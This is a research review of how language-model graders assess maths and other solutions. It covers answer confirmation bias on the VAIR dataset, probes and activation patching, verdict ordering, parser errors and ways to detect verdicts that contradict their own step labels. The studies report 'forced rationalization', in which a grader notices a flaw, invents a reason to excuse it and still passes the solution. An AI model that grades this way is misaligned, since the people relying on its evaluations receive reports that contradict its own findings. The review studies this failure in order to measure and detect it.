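A grader that can solve a problem itself may pass a solution because the final answer matches its own, without checking the steps. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how often this goes wrong with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These models often gave full marks to badly argued solutions that ended in the right answer. Sun and colleagues attribute much of this to answer confirmation bias, in which a right answer makes the grader more likely to judge the reasoning valid.

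### Right answers, broken arguments

Testing this requires solutions on which the shortcut fails. Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 1,001 such solutions, VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). They took correct solutions to grade-school and competition problems, damaged the reasoning in one of four ways, kept the final answer, and checked the results by hand. The table applies each kind of damage to the pens problem, whose correct working is 36 + 16 = 52.

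| Flaw | Solutions | The pens problem with this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | 258 | The question no longer gives the price of the 8 pens, but the solution still uses 2 pounds |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | 36 + 16 = 52; 8 × 2 = 16; 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Missing reasoning | 228 | 12 × 3 = 36, so the total is 52 |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | The total is 52 because 52 is the only total that fits the prices |

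None of the four flaws is a false calculation, so VAIR doesn't test solutions like the pens one, where two wrong products cancel out.

There are also two control sets of 861 solutions each. One has the original, flawless solutions. The other has solutions with bad reasoning and a wrong answer, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote on request. The shortcut works on both sets because the answer is right exactly when the reasoning is good.

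Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3. A solution with no flaws gets a 3, one with minor errors gets a 2, one with significant errors such as logical leaps gets a 1, and one that has nothing correct or relies on invented premises gets a 0. The prompt has six worked examples, including a shuffled solution that gets a 1 and a solution with an invented premise that gets a 0.

Sun and colleagues counted any mark below the full 3 as catching the flaw, so a grader that took off a single point succeeded.

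### Good at solving, worse at grading

Nine models took the test, along with 195 American adults recruited online. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Give full marks to a flawless solution | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Mark down bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
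| Mark down bad reasoning with a right answer (VAIR) | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, the oldest OpenAI model in the group, had the lowest VAIR score. GPT 5 caught 51.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best tested, caught 83.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well do better.

People scored only 6.3 points lower when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems, while GPT 5 scored at least 43 points lower. People also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading.

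The scores for people and models are hard to compare directly because people saw only problems derived from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the models also graded harder competition problems, on which they did worse. People were also harsher in general, marking down about 17% of the flawless solutions. Subtracting that from their VAIR score gives a gap of about 58 points between how often they marked down flawed and flawless solutions. The gap is between 42 and 48 points for GPT 5 and at least 73 for Claude Fable 5. By this measure, the best model was a better grader than these volunteers, though it still passed one in six flawed solutions.

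Sun and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the models scored highly on wrong-answer solutions only because they recognized Gemini's writing style. They had Gemini write 240 more wrong-answer solutions in the style of the original solutions, and the five models they retested still caught between 89% and 99.6% of them.

### Is a missing step a bad step?

The models caught most of the circular solutions. Many models struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. People were also close to chance on missing steps, which suggests that some of these solutions aren't clearly bad. If a solution to an easy word problem skips one subtraction, many readers will do the subtraction themselves. The rubric penalises logical leaps, but none of the six worked examples shows one.

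Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, ran a similar test on four small open models. The models passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which a required step had been deleted. But Madiraju asked them only whether the answer follows, and accepts that passing such a solution is then defensible if the reader can infer the missing step. It is harder to defend under a rubric that penalises logical leaps.

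Graders also fill in missing steps where no correct final answer is involved. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic problems, a solution derives "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without stating the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checked 17 disputed verdicts and found 13 mistakes by an LLM verifier. In 10 of those, the verifier had accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

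Some of the VAIR failures may occur because graders tend to fill in whatever is missing, whether or not the final answer is correct. Shuffled solutions are better evidence that graders ignore the rule, because the prompt includes an example of a shuffled solution with a score of 1.

### Missing a flaw and explaining it away

Sun and colleagues then looked at what graders wrote before they gave their marks. They had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sort each grader's reasoning by whether it solved the problem independently or traced the student's steps, and by how it handled the flaw:

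- In blind endorsement, the grader misses the flaw completely.
- In forced rationalization, the grader notices something odd but invents a reason to accept it.
- In strict rejection, the grader identifies the flaw and takes off marks.

In blind endorsement, the grader misses the error, so its report is wrong but consistent. Forced rationalization is the closest of the three to an inconsistent verdict.

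In one problem, a cyclist makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles without showing how. DeepSeek R1 flagged the missing subtraction of 15 but inferred that the student must have done it "internally". It called the omission minor and gave a 3, though under the rubric a minor error should reduce the mark to 2.

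An even clearer case comes from gpt-oss-20b, which graded under a stricter prompt that allows only "Correct" or "Incorrect" and requires "Incorrect" for any solution with logical gaps, even if the answer is right. The solution was a pompous assertion, with no calculation, that a fundraiser will take 9 hours. The grader wrote that the justification was incomplete and that steps were missing, which required a fail under the prompt, but it passed the solution because "it still meets the correctness criterion".

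Sun and colleagues chart how often this happens for each model, but the clearest count comes from 100 cases they labelled by hand to check Haiku. They found 65 strict rejections, 23 blind endorsements and 12 forced rationalizations. In about a third of the cases where a grader let a flaw through (12 of 35), it had noticed something wrong first. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

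The labels are rough. Haiku agreed with the human labels on how the grader handled the flaw in 75 of the 100 cases. One of the published examples of blind endorsement also looks mislabelled. GPT-5.4 remarked that the student's work was in "a somewhat scrambled order", decided that this was no real flaw, and gave a 3, which better fits the definition of forced rationalization.

Some of the definitions also assume the conclusion. Haiku's instructions describe independent solving as getting the answer and then glossing over the student's steps, so the link between solving independently and missing flaws is partly true by definition. There is also no category for a grader that notices an omission and sensibly judges it harmless.

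One of the main examples is a little harsh on the grader. A circular solution to a problem about toy vehicles justifies its answer of 20 trucks with invented principles, such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it a 3, and Haiku objected that the grader had credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution does state in words that 20 and twice 20 make 60, which correctly checks the answer, though it doesn't show how to find it.

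The study's larger gap is that the reasoning models wrote freely and then gave a mark, without having to label each step correct or incorrect. It therefore can't show how often a grader passes a solution after labelling a step wrong. A grader that raises an objection and then dismisses it might well label the step correct, which would leave no contradiction in its report. Measuring this would require running the same solutions through a grader that must give its final step labels before the mark.

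### What probes find inside the grader

A grader's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the internals of four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. If it predicts that property correctly on text it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property.

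Sun and colleagues trained the probe to detect whether a solution's reasoning is valid, using flawless solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones it had rejected. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new solutions of the same two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed.

Sun and colleagues then took probe readings at ten points during the grading. The probe's estimated probability of "valid" stayed near 1 for flawless solutions that passed and near 0 for flawed solutions that the model rejected. For flawed solutions that passed, it started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's internal signal that the reasoning is bad.

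A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to detect the model's coming verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning, since the verdict always matched the truth in the training examples. The flawed solutions in the third group were selected because the model went on to pass them, so the score of a probe that detects the coming verdict would rise on them whatever caused the pass.

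A second probe avoids part of this problem because its training examples include flawed solutions that passed. The table gives its results for gpt-oss-20b.

| Flaw | Flaws caught by the verdict | Flaws caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% |

If both columns cover comparable solutions, the large difference for shuffled steps means that the probe recognised at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model passed. This seems to conflict with the study's finding that a probe trained on all three groups did little better than chance on flawed solutions that had passed. Both results can hold if the probe does well on shuffled solutions and badly on most of the others.

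For shuffled solutions, the model often had the relevant information but passed the solution anyway. Sun and colleagues see this as the internal counterpart of forced rationalization. That may be too strong, because activations can record that the steps are out of order without the model treating this as an error. For missing premises, the probe and the verdict barely differ, so those failures look like ordinary missed errors.

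### Swapping in a wrong answer

Probes show what information is present but not what causes the verdict. To look for the cause, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from a different input. They took flawed solutions that a model had passed and copied each one with the answer raised by one, so that 9 became 10. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original, replaced the activations at the answer with the saved ones, and let it finish grading. The text still had the right answer, but the model processed the rest as if the answer were wrong.

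Making this replacement at every layer flipped the verdict from pass to fail in 80.5% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, 55.6% for gpt-oss-20b and 52.2% for Qwen3-4B. For the much larger Qwen3-235B, the rate was 40% to 46%, depending on the flaw. Making it at a single layer flipped the verdict less often, from 14.2% of cases for gpt-oss-20b to 47.2% for Qwen3-0.6B.

These results show that the answer influences the verdict, but they are weaker evidence that a correct answer makes graders excuse bad steps. Replacing the activations at every layer is much like changing the answer in the text, and a competent grader should reject a wrong answer even if the steps are good. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b first passed a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution, giving as its reason that a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. That was the planted error, and it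 was unrelated to the circular argument.

Sun and colleagues patched only flawed solutions. Patching flawless ones in the same way would help separate the two explanations. If their verdicts flipped just as often, the flips would show only that graders check answers. Sun and colleagues report that patched graders traced the student's steps more often and that blind endorsement fell sharply, as answer confirmation bias would predict. But their scheme counts the algebra case as a strict rejection, so some of the apparent improvement in checking steps comes from the grader noticing a wrong answer.

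### Does training cause it?

Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for reaching the right final answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that this teaches models to produce and confirm answers but not to check arguments. They didn't test the idea. Doing so would require training comparable models under different rewards.

If they are right, it may be surprising that the process reward models in the study, which are trained to judge individual steps, had much the same weakness. The best of them on VAIR was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Sun and colleagues failed a solution if the model scored any step below 0.5, so its verdicts couldn't contradict its step scores. It caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, and it also failed about a fifth of the flawless ones. On the flawed solutions it passed, the lowest step score averaged above 0.8, so it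 had missed the errors.

The way developers label training data may explain this. They often have a language model continue a solution from a given step many times, then label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can recover from a missing or misplaced step, so a bad step can get a good label. Sun and colleagues offer this as a conjecture too.

### Other subjects and natural errors

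VAIR covers only mathematics, where it is usually clear whether a step follows. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a related test with questions from medicine, finance and other subjects. A model wrote a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and the same model then judged what it had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ten models averaged 0.58. When the answer was also wrong, they averaged 0.79.

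Oddly, though, GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than guessing, while the much older GPT-4o scored a perfect 1. A low score can also mean that the model failed to write a wrong explanation, so the test doesn't measure judging alone.

The flaws in both studies are artificial. Yeadon and colleagues used physics solutions containing only errors that the models made themselves, and found a smaller difference. Without a reference answer, their eight graders flagged about 65% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 52% of those with right answers. The two sets contain different errors, so the difference may not be due to the final answers. The graders also flagged about 35% of the flawless solutions, so the 52% is only about 17 points above their false-alarm rate. Giving the graders the right answer didn't help them find errors in solutions that had reached it.

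The error undermined the main argument in only two of the 24 solutions that had a right answer and an error in the reasoning. In one, about how a mute changes the sound of a violin, the solver had to say whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The solver correctly answered "down", but argued about the amplitude instead. In the other 22, the solver had repaired or abandoned the faulty step, or the answer didn't depend on it.

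## Do scoring habits, output format and parsing also produce inconsistent verdicts?

Graders also give too many marks to solutions whose final answer is wrong or missing, so answer confirmation bias can't be the only cause of inconsistent verdicts. A grader may find an error but take off too few points, or write its verdict before checking the steps. Sometimes the grader's report is consistent, but software misreads the verdict.

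### Finding an error but taking off too little

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four language models mark 224 real high-school exam answers and compared the marks with those of experts. The answers cover 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Each judge saw the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with points marked beside its key steps, and returned a total score. The judges also marked 224 solutions that language models had written to the same problems.

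| Judge | Same mark as the expert (students) | Off by 2 points or more (students) | Off by 2 points or more (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A vague rubric doesn't explain these errors. When a second person marked 50 of the student answers with the same rubric, the two human marks matched on 82% of the answers and never differed by two points or more. The judge models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

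These figures show how often a judge disagrees with an expert, which is different from how often it contradicts itself. To look for causes, Mao and colleagues took the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. A language model sorted them by cause and experts corrected the result:

- Error severity (26 cases): the student made a slip, and the judge gave more credit than the expert for the work that followed.
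- Logical rigor (20 cases): the argument had a gap, such as a missing case, that the expert penalised more heavily.
- Process norms (18 cases): the student skipped steps or left terms undefined, and the judge let it go.

All three category definitions in the sorting prompt describe a strict expert and a lenient judge, so the tally can't show how often Gemini was too harsh. It also doesn't separate errors that Gemini missed from errors that it identified but didn't penalize, and only the latter can produce an inconsistent verdict.

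One published case is clearly of that kind. A 14-point problem asks students to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at 0, its period and where it increases, and then prove an inequality. In the second line of the simplification, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, which is twice the correct value. Gemini labeled the mistake a "Major Error", but gave full credit for the value at 0 and the period, and partial credit for later steps because their logic "remained valid". It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval. Gemini gave the solution 11 points, while the expert gave it 2.

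Gemini's leniency has some justification, since sin 2x is 0 when x is 0, so doubling it makes no difference there, and carrying an error forward is a common marking practice. But the rubric in this exam is cumulative. A note of "3 points" beside a line means that the student earns three points if everything up to that line is correct, and under the prompt, the judge must award the highest cumulative score the student reached. An error in the second line should therefore have stopped the count early. Gemini's score contradicts its findings under this rule, though it is consistent with them under the more generous rule that Gemini applied instead.

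In another case, Gemini noticed that a student had tested only the first few terms of a sequence and got the final sum wrong. It deducted one point out of seven for the first fault and three out of seven for the second, giving 10 out of 14. The expert gave 5. Gemini's total matches its own deductions, so the disagreement is about how many points to deduct for each fault. A correct final answer can't have prompted the leniency, because the student's sum was wrong.

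Mao and colleagues conclude from these two cases that the problem lies less in detecting errors than in scoring them. That fits the cases, but two of their other results suggest that scoring habits are only part of the problem. When they gave the judges two marked answers to the same problem as examples, one with a high score and one with a low score, Gemini's rate of large errors fell only from 28.7% to 26.0%, and Qwen's rose slightly. If the judges had only been using the wrong scale, the examples should probably have helped more, although judges may not learn much about marking a middling answer from two extreme ones. All four judges also did better on solutions by language models than on students' solutions under the same rubrics, possibly because they have more trouble following what students write.

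### Writing the verdict first

A grader's step labels can influence its verdict only if it writes the labels first.

Let x be the problem and solution, v the list of step labels, and y the overall verdict. A grader that writes its labels first produces a report with probability

P(v | x) × P(y | x, v)

and a grader that writes its verdict first produces one with probability

P(y | x) × P(v | x, y)

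In the second formula, the model generates the verdict y from x alone and then generates the labels conditioned on y, so the verdict influences the labels rather than the reverse.

This backward influence can hide contradictions. Suppose a grader that writes its verdict first passes 30 out of 100 flawed solutions. If it then checks the steps without being influenced by the verdict and flags the error 90% of the time, 27 reports are inconsistent. If the verdict biases its step labels and it flags the error only 20% of the time, just 6 are inconsistent, but it has mislabelled the faulty step in 24 solutions instead of 3. A low rate of contradictions can therefore be a sign of worse step labels.

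The order should matter less for reasoning models, because a verdict at the top of the visible reply can depend on checks they made before writing it.

Mao and colleagues describe their judges as reasoning before scoring, but their basic prompt asks for the overall score and then a brief explanation. They also tried a prompt that puts step-by-step verification before the score. With that prompt, Gemini's rate of large errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8%, or about 14 more answers out of 224. The rate should have fallen if the order were the main problem.

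This is a poor test of order, though, because the new prompt also told the judge to look at whether the steps after the first error were "logically consistent (follow-through)". That may have encouraged the kind of credit that inflated the trigonometry score. Gemini 3 Pro is a reasoning model, so it could already check the answer before writing a score. With 224 answers, some of the difference may also be chance.

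*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using fact-checking. Three small models judged claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset Xu used, and wrote either the verdict or the justification first.

| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The differences are small, and for Qwen3-8B the verdict was slightly more accurate when it came first. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in a passage over several rounds and not necessarily from left to right. It settled on its verdict within the first few rounds, whichever order the prompt specified, and filled in most of the justification afterwards. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* attributes this to the task being easy enough to decide without much deliberation. Checking a twenty-step proof is harder,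 so the order could matter more there.

By contrast, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to score short texts from 0 to 2, and the scores agreed better with human ratings when the model gave the score before the explanation. A judgment like that may not need intermediate work. Stopping after the score also cut the output from about 150 tokens (words or word fragments) to 10.

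None of these experiments counted how often a grader's step labels contradicted its verdict under both orders. Putting the checks first is still the sensible default when the verdict is supposed to follow from them, but the case for it rests more on how language models generate text than on measured gains.

### Leaving out the reasons

A grader that gives only a verdict can't contradict its own findings, because it reports none. But its verdicts may become less reliable.

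Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this by having LLM judges compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if swapping the order changed its preference. The judges explained themselves before choosing in the main experiment, but had to choose without giving reasons in a follow-up.

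Most judges became less consistent when they didn't give written reasons. On pairs of similar quality, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a difference between weaker and stronger models. Their main results don't fit that interpretation neatly, because Qwen3-30B was the more consistent of the two on those pairs when both gave reasons. It is therefore unclear which judges can do without written reasons.

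Giving a judge room to reason can make it less accurate at marking solutions against a reference. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the question, the reference and a solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Thirteen of the judges did this twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with a limit of 8,192. On mathematics, eight of the thirteen were more accurate with the shorter limit, but on general reasoning, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, eight were more accurate with the longer one.

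One judge, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on a set of grade-school problems when it was allowed to reason. Laddha and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated in solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong answer. They suggest that the judge followed the student's argument and was misled by plausible steps.

But these results apply only to grading by final answer. Laddha and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched, and in the prompt for quick verdicts they told the judge to look only at that answer. A judge that marked the pens solution wrong because of its two incorrect products would have lost accuracy in their test.

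An output format can also remove the reasons by accident. Developers often require a model to reply in fixed fields so software can read the result. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning. When it had to submit its answers to the same problems through a forced function call, it filled in the fields without any visible reasoning and solved 10%. The test involved solving problems rather than grading solutions, and the model is old, but a grader without hidden reasoning could have the same difficulty if its form has space only for labels and a verdict.

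### When software reads the wrong verdict

A program called a parser usually has to find the verdict in the grader's report. Laddha and colleagues' parser tries six methods in order and stops at the first that works. It looks for a verdict in a box, then one in bold type, then a labelled phrase such as "verdict: ...". Next it checks how the reply begins, and then it looks for sentences such as "the solution is ...". If all of these fail, it takes whichever of the words "correct" and "incorrect" appears last.

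That final fallback can create a contradiction that the grader never made. Suppose a grader is applying the every-step rule to the pens solution and writes this invented report:

> Step 1 is incorrect, since 12 × 3 is 36. Step 2 is incorrect, since 8 × 2 is 16. I fail this solution, although its total of 52 pounds is correct.

The report is consistent, and a human reader would record a fail. But it has no boxed, bold or labelled verdict, and the last matching word is "correct", so the fallback records a pass. If another part of the program collects the step labels, the stored result is two flagged steps and a passing verdict, which will look like the grader's mistake to anyone who sees only the stored result.

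The fallback also mishandles negation. It recognises "incorrect" as a separate word, but it would still count a report that ends "so I can't call this correct" as a pass.

The rule can have this effect, but the example doesn't show how often it does. The judges in *SLMJURY* didn't label steps, and their longer replies mostly gave the verdict in a box, which the parser checks first. The parser found a verdict in over 99.8% of the best judges' replies. Missing verdicts were therefore not a major problem for these judges, but the invented report above would also count as a success by this measure.

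When a grader's report contains more than one verdict, the recorded result depends on which one the parser takes. Suppose a report on the pens solution begins "Verdict: correct", then identifies the two wrong products, and ends "Verdict: incorrect". A parser that takes the first verdict records a pass with two flagged steps, while one that takes the last records a fail, which fits the findings. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the LLM judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, uses the last match so that the judge can discuss possible verdicts before giving its final one.

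*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured a more extreme shortcut. Some evaluation software doesn't let the judge write its reply, and instead takes the verdict letter with the highest first-token probability as the decision. Across the paper's tests, judges opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other on 0 to 5.5% of pairs. A larger problem was that three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. For those pairs, reading a verdict from the first token anyway returned whichever response came first.

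Asking a grader for its reasons first keeps it from committing to a verdict too early, but it can make the verdict harder to find in the output. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), models that answer questions about images produced messier output when they explained first. Further training on a fixed format removed most of the parsing errors.

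### Having another model read the report

A developer can also replace the parser with a second language model that reads the whole report and identifies its verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) compared the two methods in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They asked 68 models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each model had to begin with a line reading "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" and then explain why. A parser read the verdict line, and three other models read the full text.

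For the typical model, the two methods almost always agreed, with a median agreement rate of 99.9% for two of the readers and 96.8% for the third. But for one version of gpt-oss-20b, altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests, the readers agreed with the verdict line on only 63% to 66% of replies. This model wrote "vulnerable" almost every time, even when its explanation seemed to conclude that the code was safe.

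The parser reported the line correctly. The contradiction was in the model's own output, and the prompt required the verdict before the explanation. The example shows that a verdict can sharply contradict the reasons given for it, and that the recorded result then depends on which of the two the software reads.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested the models on pairs of flawed and repaired code, and a model scored only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. Reading the full text raised the altered model's score from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18. But a model that flagged code at random 64% of the time would score about 0.23 (0.64 × 0.36). The higher score therefore doesn't show that the explanations were right, since it could come from more varied answers rather than better ones.

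The parser also missed verdicts for 14.1% of the pieces of code graded by Ministral-3-8B, because the model often put its verdicts in bold type. A more tolerant parser missed 0.5% and raised the model's score from 0.083 to 0.114. Missing verdicts like these are easier to notice than reversed ones.

The model readers made mistakes too. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, often took a reply with the line "not vulnerable" to mean that the code was vulnerable, which lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.111 to 0.064. In a separate check, Grok 4.3 was given 86 empty replies and reported "not vulnerable" for every one.

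Across 68 models, switching from the parser to a model reader changed the score by a median of 0.001, but the change for individual models ranged from −0.11 to +0.17. Extraction errors therefore matter little for most models but seriously affect a few. The prompt required a fixed verdict line, so these errors may well affect graders that end in free prose more.

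## How can an inconsistent verdict be detected, and which half of it is wrong?

A short program can find inconsistent verdicts without checking any mathematics if the grader's output has a fixed format and the acceptance rule is written down. Working out whether the flag or the pass is wrong takes more effort.

### Checking the labels against the verdict

The check has four stages:

1. Require the grader to return one label for each numbered step and a separate verdict, in a form that software can read.
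2. State the acceptance rule in the grader's prompt, and build the same rule into the program.
3. Have the program work out which verdict the labels allow, and compare it with the one the grader gave.
4. Log every mismatch, along with the grader's full report.

The judge in *ChainUQ* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust a model's answer, returns labels in a suitable format, a JSON list with a 0 or 1 for each step. In this format, the pens report has the labels [0, 0, 1] and the verdict 1. The program logs this as a mismatch under the every-step rule. Under partial credit, it compares the points for the unflagged steps with the pass mark.

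When the grader fails a solution but marks no step wrong, the verdict should go in a separate log, because the solution may only be incomplete. If the grader had a field for listing anything missing, its entries would explain many of these verdicts.

The program should also check that there are as many labels as steps. Mazdarani and Toxtli count a malformed reply as a wrong answer, which is fair when measuring accuracy but would distort a count of contradictions. The program should log the full report because the parser may have misread the verdict, and a person can usually rule that out in seconds.

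Requiring a label for every step can also change how well the grader finds errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on finding the first wrong step in solutions to olympiad problems, once by naming the step directly and once by labelling every step. Labelling every step improved the results of 12 models and worsened those of the other 11. On a 100-point score that combines accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52 to 63, while the weaker Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45 to 34.

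### When the findings are in prose

Many graders explain their verdict in a paragraph without labeling anything. Simple code can't reliably tell whether a paragraph supports a verdict, so a second language model has to judge that. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* includes such an auditor. Its judges mark answers to medical and scientific questions one rubric criterion at a time, giving each criterion a written critique and a verdict of true or false. The auditor, gpt-oss-120b, receives the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decides whether the critique supports the verdict.

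Under the auditor's instructions, a true verdict is consistent only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion, while a false verdict is consistent if even one part is missing, contradicted or insufficient. This is much like the every-step rule, applied to a paragraph. The auditor must also mark a pair inconsistent if the critique is too vague to support the verdict, so the consistency rate counts vague critiques as failures along with real contradictions.

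The study compared consistency rates in eight settings, one for each combination of two judges, two models whose answers they graded, and two subjects. In seven of the eight, true-or-false verdicts were consistent with their critiques more often than scores from 0 to 10 were. Grading all the criteria in one call made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, substantially less consistent, but had mixed effects on gpt-oss-20b.

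Critiques also matched the verdict more often when the judge wrote the verdict first, again in seven settings. As with step labels, this may only mean that the verdict influenced the critique. Judges that wrote the verdict first correctly accepted more of the satisfied criteria than judges that wrote the critique first, but they also wrongly accepted more of the unsatisfied ones.

The auditor can make mistakes too, and the same model often misread verdicts in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test. The auditor's input also includes the original answer, so its assessment of that answer may influence its decision. Withholding the answer would probably help, but a person should still read a sample of the auditor's decisions.

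The meta-verification prompt by Rahman and colleagues combines this check with regrading every step, by a different method if necessary. Regrading can find more faults, but if the second model returns only a single objection, it is unclear whether the grader's verdict was inconsistent or the second model graded the solution differently. Counting contradictions requires the second model to report its consistency check separately from its regrading.

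### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch proves that the grader made at least one mistake, but it may have made two. Suppose the pens solution reads 12 × 3 = 36, 8 × 2 = 14 and 36 + 14 = 50. If the grader flags the first line, misses the error in the second and passes the solution, both the flag and the pass are wrong.

Agreement between labels and verdict doesn't prove that either is right. The clearest evidence comes from Mazdarani and Toxtli, who gave their graders correct solutions to linear equations with valid but unusual detours. Some add the same term to both sides, and others square both sides and then check every candidate. An exact-arithmetic program confirmed that each was valid.

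| Grader | Valid standard solutions rejected | Valid unusual solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

Most of these rejections were probably consistent. Qwen3-14B called 16.1% of the unusual solutions valid and found no wrong step in 16.1%. For Phi-4-Reasoning, both figures were 14.7%. The figures would match like this if the graders flagged a step whenever they rejected a solution. A consistency check would miss these errors because the flag and the rejection agree, even though both are wrong. Mazdarani and Toxtli think the graders often treat the first unfamiliar move as an error. Larger models may well do better on equations this simple.

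### Missed errors

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of grader mistake. An under-critical grader accepts every step of a flawed solution, and an over-critical grader rejects a correct step in a flawless one. In one under-critical example, a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the grader repeated the faulty arithmetic and accepted it.

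The best evidence on missed errors in hard mathematics comes from Pandit and colleagues. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and planted no errors in them. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as incorrect. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier error or lacked sufficient justification. A solution passed only if every step did, and the team applied the same rule to each grader's step labels to get that grader's verdict.

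| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% |

Weaker graders marked almost everything correct. All four models date from 2025, and current ones probably miss fewer errors. GPT-5 rejected more of the flawed solutions than its step accuracy might suggest, because those solutions contained about five wrong steps on average and flagging one was enough to reject the solution.

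Many of the missed errors were gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, while the mathematicians rejected them.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) examined the wording a judge uses when it accepts a bad step. They took 450 solutions in which people had marked every step correct and had a language model replace one middle step in each with a plausible line that doesn't follow. Some replacements are true statements in the wrong place, such as "4! = 24" where the argument needs "5! = 120". When the judge, o4-mini, caught the bad step, it used phrases such as "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context". When it accepted the step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step".

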